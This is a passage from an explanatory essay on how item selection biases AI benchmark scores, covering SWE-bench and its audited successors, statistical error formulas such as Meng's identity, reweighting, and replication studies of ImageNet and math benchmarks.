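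SWE-bench has much stricter rules for its items. Each one comes from an *issue*, a bug report or feature request posted on GitHub, and a *pull request*, the code change that a programmer submitted to resolve it. The model receives the issue and the project's code as it was before the change, and has to write its own fix that passes the pull request's tests.

Jimenez and colleagues selected 12 code repositories from a list of the most downloaded Python packages. They wanted popular projects because these tend to be better maintained, with clearer guidelines for contributors and more thorough tests. They collected 93,139 pull requests from the 12 repositories.

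The team kept only pull requests that the project's maintainers had approved, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. That left 11,407. They then installed the old code and ran the tests with and without the fix, keeping an item only if everything ran and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also tried to remove items whose tests relied on function names introduced by the fix, since nobody could guess those names from the issue. 2,294 items remained, or 2.5% of the original pull requests.

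| Repository | What the software does | Share of pull requests | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Websites | 18.2% | 37.1% |
| SymPy | Algebra | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 16.3% | 10.0% |
| Sphinx | Documentation | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Matplotlib | Charts | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| pytest | Software testing | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| xarray | Labelled data arrays | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Astropy | Astronomy | 10.2% | 4.1% |
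| Pylint | Checking code for errors | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Requests | Web requests | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| seaborn | Statistical charts | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Flask | Small web applications | 2.6% | 0.5% |

Django and Matplotlib began with almost the same number of pull requests, but 5.0% of Django's passed the filters, compared with 1.1% of Matplotlib's. The filters favour projects whose programmers link each change to an issue and add tests, and whose old versions still install easily. The filtering doubled Django's share of the total, and Django and SymPy together now supply more than half of the benchmark. This mix affects the kind of problem a model faces. For example, about a third of the Matplotlib items have an image in the issue, compared with 2% of all items.

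None of these rules could correct the choice of repositories, because a filter can only remove items. A pollster who interviews people at a railway station and discards everyone who isn't registered to vote still has a sample of rail travellers. Similarly, even if all 2,294 items were flawless, they would still come from popular, open-source Python projects with good tests, so they would be weak evidence about how a model handles a bank's forty-year-old payment system or a small company's undocumented code.

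The requirement for tests also excludes many potential examples. Jimenez and colleagues dropped it for a separate training set and collected about 19,000 examples from 37 other repositories. Those examples were good enough to train on, but without tests the team could not have scored a model's answers automatically.

### The human-checked subset

Jimenez and colleagues also released SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 relatively self-contained items from 11 of the 12 repositories. It made testing cheaper but did not change the sampling frame.

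SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), became the standard version. OpenAI had found that some issues in the original were too vague and that some tests rejected correct fixes. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Releases SWE-bench Verified*, 93 experienced Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly selected items, and the final 500 came from this set. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one. Many of the discarded items were probably unfair, though reviewers may also have discarded some that were merely hard.

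SWE-bench Verified used probability sampling followed by expert review, but it drew its 1,699 items from SWE-bench. Those items could represent the rest of SWE-bench, but sampling them did not make SWE-bench more representative of software engineering. The 500 items kept after review all came from the same 12 repositories, and their solutions were still on the public web.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 items make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the other 362 items did not get the same audit. If the 82 items were impossible, the highest legitimate score would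 be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so there was very little room left to measure progress.

One of the faulty items is a change to Pylint. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such items in 2023, but this one passed both their automatic check and three human reviewers.

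OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's items. Each model could reproduce parts of the real fix or issue text for some items. In one case, Google's model did so when given only the item's identification number. More careful review of the items couldn't have prevented this, because they came from public code that AI companies use for training.

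The research group Epoch AI, by contrast, still runs 484 of the SWE-bench Verified items, although the *SWE-bench Verified* page on its benchmarking site carries the label "Flawed". That is defensible if the aim is to continue an existing series of scores and readers can see the warning.

### SWE-bench Pro and after

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which researchers at the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Pro has longer tasks and a wider sampling frame, with a new set of repositories, some of them private. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro, but its designers still made test items from projects' past changes.

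In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the 731 public items were broken, and retracted the recommendation less than five months after it was made. An automatic check had flagged 286 items. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. In a separate review, engineers counted 249 broken items. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for one space, but the hidden test expected two.

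*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had reported a separate audit of the full set that put the share of unsolvable items at 15 to 24%. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because it also counted items with tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Without the items where that was the main fault, its two reviews give roughly 23% and 25%, which is closer to the post's estimate.

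The best models were passing 80.3% of the public items by then, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of the items had been impossible, no model could have passed more than 70%, so the best models must have been passing some of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of those passes. Models may also have guessed or remembered what the project's programmers had done.

OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use because it sells the models they measure. But here it was withdrawing its own advice about a test on which models were doing well, and an outside audit had found similar faults. Its explanation is also convincing. Programmers write issues and pull requests for each other, often after long discussions, and they write tests to check a particular change. Nobody intended the issue text to be complete instructions, or the tests to accept every correct solution. Stricter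 filters can remove the worst mismatches, but new ones keep appearing.

This time, OpenAI asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, instead of naming a replacement. Such benchmarks would be slower and more expensive to produce. OpenAI had already pointed to GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work, as an example of this approach. Experts write GDPval's tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the results.

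Other benchmarks based on SWE-bench address particular gaps in its sampling frame. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists versions that extend the method to Java and several other languages, and a multimodal version for issues with images. The SWE-bench team moved further from this method in May 2026 with ProgramBench, which tests whether models can write substantial programs from scratch.

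### When convenience is a good reason

Sometimes the material that is easy to get also suits the benchmark's purpose. Paullada and colleagues accept a task as a benchmark if it closely matches a real use and the data resemble what the system will encounter there. A company that sells a revision app for the American medical licensing exam should test its model on practice questions for that exam. The same questions are much weaker evidence of how well the model would treat patients. One of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on medical AI, had found that multiple-choice results did not predict performance in the clinic well.

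A convenience sample can also be enough for a quick check. A research scientist told Hardy and colleagues that a drop in scores had led his team to find a mistake before releasing a model. Almost any fixed set of reasonable items can serve that purpose, because developers are only comparing two versions of one model to see whether something has gone wrong.

Low scores can be informative in another way. When SWE-bench came out, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items. Some of the items were unfair, but they came from popular projects with good documentation, which are presumably easier to work on than most code. It was therefore reasonable to conclude that models of the time would struggle with messier code too. An 80% score on the same projects doesn't support the conclusion that a model would do well on messier code.

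Designers may also use convenient data out of habit. Ott and colleagues urge them to start from the most pressing uses "rather than merely orienting on easy access to existing data sources". A rough test of whether a choice rests on more than habit is whether the designer would still make it if every alternative were just as easy to obtain. Jimenez and colleagues have a fairly good answer for GitHub, since it offers real problems and a steady supply of new ones, but it would be harder to explain why Django should supply 37% of the problems.

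## What does a convenience sample do to a score, in statistical terms?

Suppose a designer builds a thousand-item benchmark from old exam papers because they are free, and a model gets 87.5% of the items right. Its true accuracy, the share it would get right in the whole population of items the benchmark is meant to represent, is probably different. Part of the difference is *chance error*: a different thousand items from the same papers would have given a slightly different score. This error shrinks as the number of items grows. The rest is *selection bias*, which arises because exam papers contain a different mix of problems from the population, and adding more exam papers does not reduce it.

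### Chance error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual formulas. If a model scores s on n independent items, each marked right or wrong, then

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

95% confidence interval = s ± 1.96 × standard error

If researchers drew new items many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. For a score of 80%, the interval extends about 7.8 points either way with 100 items, 2.5 points with 1,000 and 0.8 points with 10,000.

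Convenient items often come in batches, which makes the chance error larger than this formula gives. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that gets one question about a passage wrong is more likely to get others about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error for one model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Adding passages would reduce this error much more than adding questions about the same passages.

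All these formulas assume that the items (or the passages) were drawn at random from a larger population, which Miller describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". A convenience sample violates this assumption, but the formulas still produce an interval, and nothing in the interval shows the violation.

### A benchmark with the wrong mix

Exams that don't allow calculators use unusually easy numbers, as Bean and colleagues observed about the AIME. In an invented example, 70% of the problems in the population have easy numbers (type A) and 30% have awkward ones (type B). The benchmark comes from old exams, so it is 95% type A and 5% type B.

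| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | True accuracy | Expected benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 40% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Model 2 | 85% | 60% | 77.5% | 83.75% |

Model 1's true accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%, and its expected benchmark score is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%. The same calculations for model 2 give 77.5% and 83.75%. So model 2 is more accurate, but the benchmark ranks model 1 first, even though every item is fair and has a correct answer key.

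The benchmark has 25 percentage points too few type B items. Model 1 is 50 points worse on type B than on type A, so its score is too high by 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 points. Model 2 is 25 points worse on type B, so its score is too high by 6.25 points. If both models had been 50 points worse on type B, both scores would have been 12.5 points too high and the ranking would have been right. A ranking goes wrong when the difference between two models' biases is larger than the real gap between them. Here the biases differ by 6.25 points and the real gap is 2.5 points.

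A benchmark can rank models correctly without having exactly the right mix of items. These two models would tie on a benchmark with 20% type B items, so a benchmark with 25% would rank model 2 first, although it would still overstate both scores.

With 1,000 items and a score of 87.5%, the 95% interval for model 1 runs from about 85.5% to 89.5%, well above its true accuracy of 75%. With 10,000 items, the interval would narrow to about 86.9% to 88.1%, but the score would still be 12.5 points too high.

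Extra items also make the wrong ranking more consistent. Model 2 would still come first by luck about one time in five on a 100-item version of this benchmark, but less than one time in a hundred on a 1,000-item version (assuming the models' mistakes are unrelated within each type).

Better analysis of the same scores doesn't help either. Miller recommends comparing two models item by item, which reduces chance error when both tend to miss the same items. In the 1,000-item version, treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.7 to 6.8 points for model 1's lead. If the models' results on individual items had a correlation of 0.5, the item-by-item method would narrow the interval to about 1.6 to 5.9 points. This is good advice for reducing chance error, but here the narrower interval would make a researcher more confident in a lead that doesn't exist.

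The numbers are invented, so they show only that a reversal can happen. Measuring how often it happens requires experiments with real items.

### Reweighting

The bias in this example is easy to remove if the designer can identify each item's type and estimate the population shares. The designer computes a model's accuracy on each type separately, then averages the two results, weighting each by its population share. For model 1, that gives 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%, which is the correct 75%. This makes each type B item count about eight times as much as each type A item. Pollsters similarly give young respondents more weight when too few of them answer a survey.

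Reweighting increases the chance error. Type B now makes up 30% of the result, but a 1,000-item benchmark has only 50 type B items. The margin for model 1 grows from 2 points to about 4.3, roughly what a random sample of 390 items would give. Reweighting does remove the false result, and model 2 now leads by the correct 2.5 points on average, but the margin on that lead is about 6 points either way, too wide to establish it. Collecting more type B items would help more than enlarging the benchmark in its old proportions.

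The estimated shares also have to be accurate enough. If the designer estimated type B at only 15% of the population, the reweighted scores would be 82.5% for model 1 and 81.25% for model 2, which is still the wrong order.

For SWE-bench, some of the shares are available. Reweighting the results so that each of its 12 projects counted in proportion to the pull requests it originally supplied would roughly halve Django's weight. This would undo the filters' effect on the mix of projects, but not their effect on which pull requests survived within each project. It also couldn't account for the thousands of projects that were never in the benchmark, since they have no results to reweight. For a construct like "reasoning", nobody knows the shares, or even which types of item to count.

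Reweighting also assumes that the items of each type in the benchmark resemble the items of that type in the population. The same assumption can fail badly in surveys of people. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. The Census Bureau's survey had about 75,000 responses per wave and was weighted for race and education, among other things, but in May 2021 it still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. People who answered presumably differed from those who didn't in ways the weights did not capture.

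A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, gave an estimate 17 percentage points above the official figure. At the same point, the estimate from a panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by only about 4 points. The panel's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

### Meng's identity

Xiao-Li Meng, a Harvard statistician and one of Bradley's co-authors, had already derived a formula for errors of this kind. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proved that for a sample of n items from a population of N,

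error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

For a benchmark, the error is the score minus the true accuracy. The first term, ρ, is the correlation across all N items between whether an item is in the benchmark and whether the model gets it right, with each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is positive if the benchmark's items are easier for the model than the rest of the population, and negative if they are harder. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of correctness across the population. It equals √(p(1 − p)) for a true accuracy of p, so it is largest, at 0.5, when p is 50%.

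The error equals the covariance between selection and correctness, divided by n/N, the share of the population in the sample. That covariance is the correlation between selection and correctness multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of selection is √((n/N)(1 − n/N)). Substituting these in gives the formula, which holds for any sample, regardless of how it was chosen, as long as the marking is correct.

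Suppose the population has 1,000,000 items, the benchmark has 10,000, the correlation is 0.005 and the model's true accuracy is 50%. The middle term is √99, or about 9.95, so the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error for 10,000 items is about 1 point, so the interval does not contain the true accuracy.

Meng also calculates how large a random sample would have the same typical error:

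effective sample size ≈ n / ((N − n) × ρ²)

Here the answer is about 404. For estimating this model's accuracy, the 10,000 items are worth no more than 404 items drawn at random.

In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that the benchmark includes 1.05% of the items the model would get right and 0.95% of those it would get wrong. A designer would be unlikely to notice that difference, but the correlation is five times as large as random sampling would typically produce, which is about 1/√N, or 0.001 in either direction.

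Meng's value of 0.005 comes from a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election. The data suggested a negative correlation of about that size between supporting Donald Trump and saying so to the survey. With such a correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as informative as 400 random ones. Meng's summary is "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves", because the usual margin of error for 2.3 million responses would be tiny.

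Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated the same effect with AI systems. They took 68,371 language-model responses that users had rated from 1 to 100 and treated them as the whole population, so that they knew the true averages. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as responses the user had chosen. As the samples grew, the bias persisted, and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average fell well below 95%.

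When Kawano and colleagues sampled 5% of the responses, the correlation between selection and rating had an absolute value of 0.029. By Meng's formula, those roughly 3,400 ratings estimated the overall average about as accurately as 63 random ones would. The bias was about as large as in a typical opt-in online survey. They add that using an AI judge to predict the missing ratings, a popular way to supplement small samples, does not solve the problem, because researchers correct the judge against the ratings they have, which are also unrepresentative.

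### Where the identity fails

Meng's formula requires a population that somebody could count, such as a company's customer conversations or the pull requests in 12 code repositories. Nobody can count all reasoning problems, and a program that generates arithmetic questions may be able to produce an unlimited number of them.

This makes the correlation hard to interpret for most constructs. In the example with types A and B, model 1's expected score is 12.5 points too high whatever the population size. For a 10,000-item benchmark, that bias implies a correlation of 0.029 if the population has one million items, and 0.0029 if it has a hundred million. So a correlation of 0.005 could reflect a small bias or a very large one, and we can't tell which without a value for N.

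The effective sample size is easier to use because its formula doesn't include N. It is approximately σ² divided by the squared error. For model 1, that is 0.1875 / 0.0156, or 12, so the exam-based benchmark is about as accurate as 12 random items would be, however many thousands of items it has. For model 2, whose bias is smaller, the effective sample size is about 45. A benchmark therefore has no single effective sample size, since the same items can be a worse sample for one model than for another.

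Even with a countable population, designers can't calculate the correlation from the benchmark alone, because they have no results for the items they left out. With those results, they would already know the true accuracy. Meng suggests borrowing plausible values from similar studies where the true result later became known, as it does after an election, but this rarely happens with benchmarks.

### Biased averages and useful rankings

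Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), from the team that ran the Facebook survey, objected to using the identity as a general measure of quality. Their paper, *Big data, big problems*, replied to an early version of Bradley and colleagues' paper, which had calculated that 250,000 responses were worth only 20 random ones. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but pointed out that the calculation applies only to estimates of an average. The team had designed the survey to detect changes and compare places, and a random sample of 20 Americans couldn't rank 50 states.

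They used simulations to find out how large a random sample had to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did. It took nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021, when the survey's ranking was close to its worst, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. These sample sizes are much smaller than 250,000 but far larger than 20.

Bradley and colleagues' published paper also found that the ranking improved, with its rank correlation with the official figures rising from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May, where 1 would be a perfect match. Over roughly the same period, the error in the national average grew, having been only a few points in January. The survey therefore correctly showed that vaccination was rising but exaggerated how fast.

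Reinhart and Tibshirani were defending their own survey, but their argument about rankings seems right and also applies to benchmarks. A ranking can be correct despite selection bias if the bias is similar for every model, or if the real gaps between models are large. The states became easier to rank as their vaccination rates moved apart. Similarly, a moderately biased benchmark may reliably separate a model with a true accuracy of 40% from one with 80%. It is much less useful when the leading models are within a few points of each other, and those are often the comparisons that buyers and journalists care about.

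### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

It also matters what a score is supposed to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the fixed set of items in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all potential items similar to those.

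Benchmark accuracy can be uncertain even though the items are fixed, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Running the benchmark repeatedly reduces this uncertainty, and enough runs almost eliminate it. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the benchmark might have contained other items, and more runs don't reduce that uncertainty. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, unlimited runs would remove two thirds of the variance in the score, and only more items could reduce the rest.

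Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test based on MMLU). NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Suppose two models take a 200-item benchmark and always give the same answers when they repeat it. The first gets 150 right and the second gets 144, so the first model's benchmark accuracy is certainly 3 points higher. But the models differ on only 30 items, of which the first gets 18 right and the second gets 12. That split could easily come from luck in the choice of items. The 95% interval for the difference in generalized accuracy runs from about −2.4 to +8.4 points, so the second model might well do better on a new set of similar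 items.

The most common method, a simple average with the usual standard error, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, where the items are fixed, its intervals are too wide because they include uncertainty from sampling items. Keller and colleagues favour the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the models' capabilities and the items' difficulties together. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data.

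Their method can also show where the uncertainty comes from. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic task, they were less consistent on each question, and their performance varied less between questions. Extra questions would therefore be relatively more useful for the table task, and repeated runs for the logic task.

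None of these intervals allows for selection bias. They are based on the assumption that the benchmark's items are drawn from a wider population, defined as items similar to those in the benchmark. In the example with types A and B, this population would also be 95% type A, so model 1's generalized accuracy would be 87.5%. An interval of 85.5% to 89.5% would be correct for that population, but it would exclude the 75% that model 1 gets on the population that matters to the user. NIST includes the word "similar" in its definition, but somebody who reads only the term "generalized accuracy" could easily think it covers a broader population.

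NIST's results also suggest that reweighting a benchmark to get the right mix of difficulty, as judged by people, might remove very little of the bias in models' scores. The question writers' difficulty labels for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

For agents, the number of items may not be the main limit on chance error. An agent's score depends on both the model and its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed how reliably 22 agent benchmarks ranked models. It measured reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation relevant to the ranking that reflects lasting differences between models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097, because some models happen to suit some scaffolds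 and most benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds.

Spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. That makes sense if each benchmark favours different models, since the advantages partly cancel. They would not cancel if all nine benchmarks left out the same kinds of task because those tasks were hard to collect or score.

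## What have experiments on item selection found?

Rebuilding a benchmark and changing only the rule for choosing items is the most direct way to see how item selection affects scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs and one of the most widely used tests of image recognition. Average accuracy changed by as much as 14 percentage points depending on the rule, but a model's score on the original benchmark still predicted its score on each new version well.

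### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet's creators collected photographs from sites such as Flickr and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues repeated these steps with other Flickr photographs from a similar period, showing each one to at least ten workers. The share of workers who picked a photograph is its *selection frequency*. The team drew three test sets of 10,000 photographs from this pool and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

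| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original photographs | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take any with a selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most often selected in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three rules are defensible. Chance error can't explain the differences, since it is at most about 1 point either way with 10,000 photographs. The gap between the first and last rows is about as large as the spread in accuracy among all the neural networks tested that came after the early network AlexNet.

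On the first of these test sets, the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, while AlexNet stayed in 64th place. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. Many researchers had expected them to lose the most, because a decade of tuning on the same photographs might have fitted them to the test rather than the task. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of smaller images, where accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. These results don't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

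Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall without changing the ranking. Suppose that every photograph has a difficulty and every model has a skill, s, and that the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a model's chance of success depends only on the gap between its skill and the difficulty, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

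where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. A harder test set has a larger μ, so every model scores lower, but the model with the larger s stays ahead. They present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that no model is relatively better at one kind of photograph than another.

### How much of the drop was an artefact?

The first test set was meant to be as easy as the original, so a drop of nearly 12 points was unexpected. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching process. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a photograph is. The Flickr pool contained many poor photographs, and some got high selection frequencies by chance. The original photographs had already passed one screening, so their high selection frequencies were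 more likely to be accurate.

They compare this to matching two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and one fair. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads all ten times, and only more flips would distinguish them from the rigged ones.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. Using the new judgments reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6 points, and a fuller statistical model to 3.6, give or take 1.5. They also repeated the matching on the first team's data, using five workers' judgments per photograph instead of ten. The drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was the cause.

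The exact figure of 3.6 depends on the statistical model, but there is strong evidence that noisy matching caused much of the drop. The two teams also disagree less than the word "artefact" suggests. Recht and colleagues had already blamed slightly harder photographs, and Engstrom and colleagues explained how those photographs got into the new test. The result is a concern for benchmark designers because a careful team tried to copy a test's difficulty and made a harder test that lowered scores by about 8 points, even though its own measurements showed a good match.

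### Reweighting existing items

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) kept the items of four language benchmarks but varied how much each one counted, recalculating the scores of 8 to 14 models per benchmark under 100,000 sets of random weights. Scores moved by up to 10% on ANLI (judging whether one text follows from another), HellaSwag (choosing what happens next) and CommonsenseQA, and by up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail (summarizing news stories). The top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half the weightings, while fewer than 0.01% of the weightings reversed a pair of models on CNN/Daily Mail.

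The 10% figure is the extreme of 100,000 tries, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Random weights typically move a score by about its ordinary standard error, which is 1.3 points for a model that gets 70% of ANLI's 1,200 items right. Over 100,000 draws, the highest and lowest scores should be roughly 12 points apart, close to what the team found. This experiment is therefore mostly another way of measuring chance error.

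It may also explain why the summaries behaved differently. An ANLI answer scores 0 or 1, but CNN/Daily Mail uses ROUGE, which gives partial credit for overlap with a reference summary. Partial scores usually vary less from item to item, so changing the weights changes the average less. A standard deviation of 12 points between summaries would be enough to produce the 3% range, compared with 46 points for right-or-wrong items at 70% accuracy.

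The reversals also depend on the gaps between models. Random weights are as likely to help one model as the other, so two models that swap places half the time must have been nearly tied to begin with. The models on CNN/Daily Mail were evidently further apart relative to the small changes in their scores.

Random weights rarely change a benchmark the way a real application might, such as by doubling the share of items that need arithmetic. Ailem and colleagues came closer by grouping items that the same models tended to fail. They then counted only one representative item per group, or gave more weight to items unlike their group's representative, and some models moved five places in the ranking. ANLI includes people's explanations of why a model failed on an item, such as that it couldn't do sums, and models tended to show similar patterns of success and failure on items with similar explanations.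 The models date from 2023 or earlier and their makers have long since replaced them, but a benchmark can still contain clusters of items that depend on one skill.

### Near-tied models

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied models with almost equal scores. They used recorded answers from thousands of open models in five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) to find items on which models from some families did better than models of similar overall ability from other families. Test designers call this *differential item functioning*. They kept the half of the items where families differed least, and weighted them to preserve the benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty.

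To avoid circularity, they selected items using models from one half of the developers and ranked the models from the other half. They also made 1,000 random selections of the same size and mix for comparison, because using any half of a benchmark will reverse the order of some closely ranked models by chance.

The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5 to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. Pairs whose scores had been within one point of each other swapped much more often.

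| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed with the selected half | Reversed with a typical random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On the first four benchmarks, the selected half reversed far more close pairs than the random halves did, so chance error alone does not explain the reversals. The selected half of WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, showed no such excess. WinoGrande is the smallest of the five benchmarks, with 1,267 items, and a random half of it reverses a third of the close pairs.

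The new order is not necessarily the right one. If Llama models are relatively better at history questions, removing those questions makes the families look more alike, but it also stops the benchmark from measuring a real strength. Zheng and Yang found no family that gained consistently across benchmarks, and close pairs from the same family also swapped ranks more often than chance would predict. The study does show that a lead of less than one point often depends on which reasonable selection of items the designer happened to make.

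### Do AIME's easy numbers mislead?

Bean and colleagues claim that success on AIME problems, which use easy numbers, is weak evidence of success on problems with larger ones. *VAR-MATH* (2025) tested models on several versions of each AIME problem with different numbers and found that scores fell. On the 2025 AIME, the score of one model with 32 billion parameters fell by 4.6%, and those of two others of the same size fell by 13.5% and 21.2%. However, the new numbers were not necessarily larger, and *VAR-MATH* attributes the falls to overfitting, made worse by contamination, and to inconsistent reasoning.

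Number size turns out to matter in GSM-Symbolic, the generated versions of GSM8K problems on which Mirzadeh and colleagues had found lower scores. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models. They found that the generated problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem:

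number load = Σ log₁₀(n)

A problem that mentions 48 friends has a load of about 1.7, and the same problem with 4,800 friends has a load of about 3.7.

Only 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the generated problems. For four of those, the drop was no longer significant once Długosz and colleagues accounted for number load. When they asked the eight models to write a short program instead of calculating in prose, larger numbers no longer predicted more mistakes.

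Eight of the 20 results were significant, far more than the one that chance would typically produce, so the original finding still has some support. But all the models answered the same 100 original problems, and if those happened to be slightly easy, many models would show a drop together. The retest covers only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, object that most studies of this kind use numbers too small to reveal arithmetic errors, and that counting right answers can't separate those errors from faulty logic. Długosz and colleagues report that in their tests on problems with much larger numbers, the reasoning often got worse too, which a calculator alone would not fix.

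The weakness persists in small models that have to answer immediately. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five such models 16,991 multiplication problems, the largest of which multiplied a three-digit number by a four-digit one, and allowed no working. The models got between 25% and 61% right. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% right when both numbers had three digits, though its wrong answers across all the problems were off by an average of just 1.1%. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also reports that accuracy falls as the number of digits increases, particularly non-zero digits.

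Results differ for leading models that can reason before answering. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten models on 220 sums and products in October 2026. The table shows scores out of 20 on each type of problem for six of them.

| Model | 20-digit products | 100-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | Total out of 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 19 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 216 |
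| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 9 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 19 | 2 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 10 | 0 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7 | 8 | 0 | 121 |

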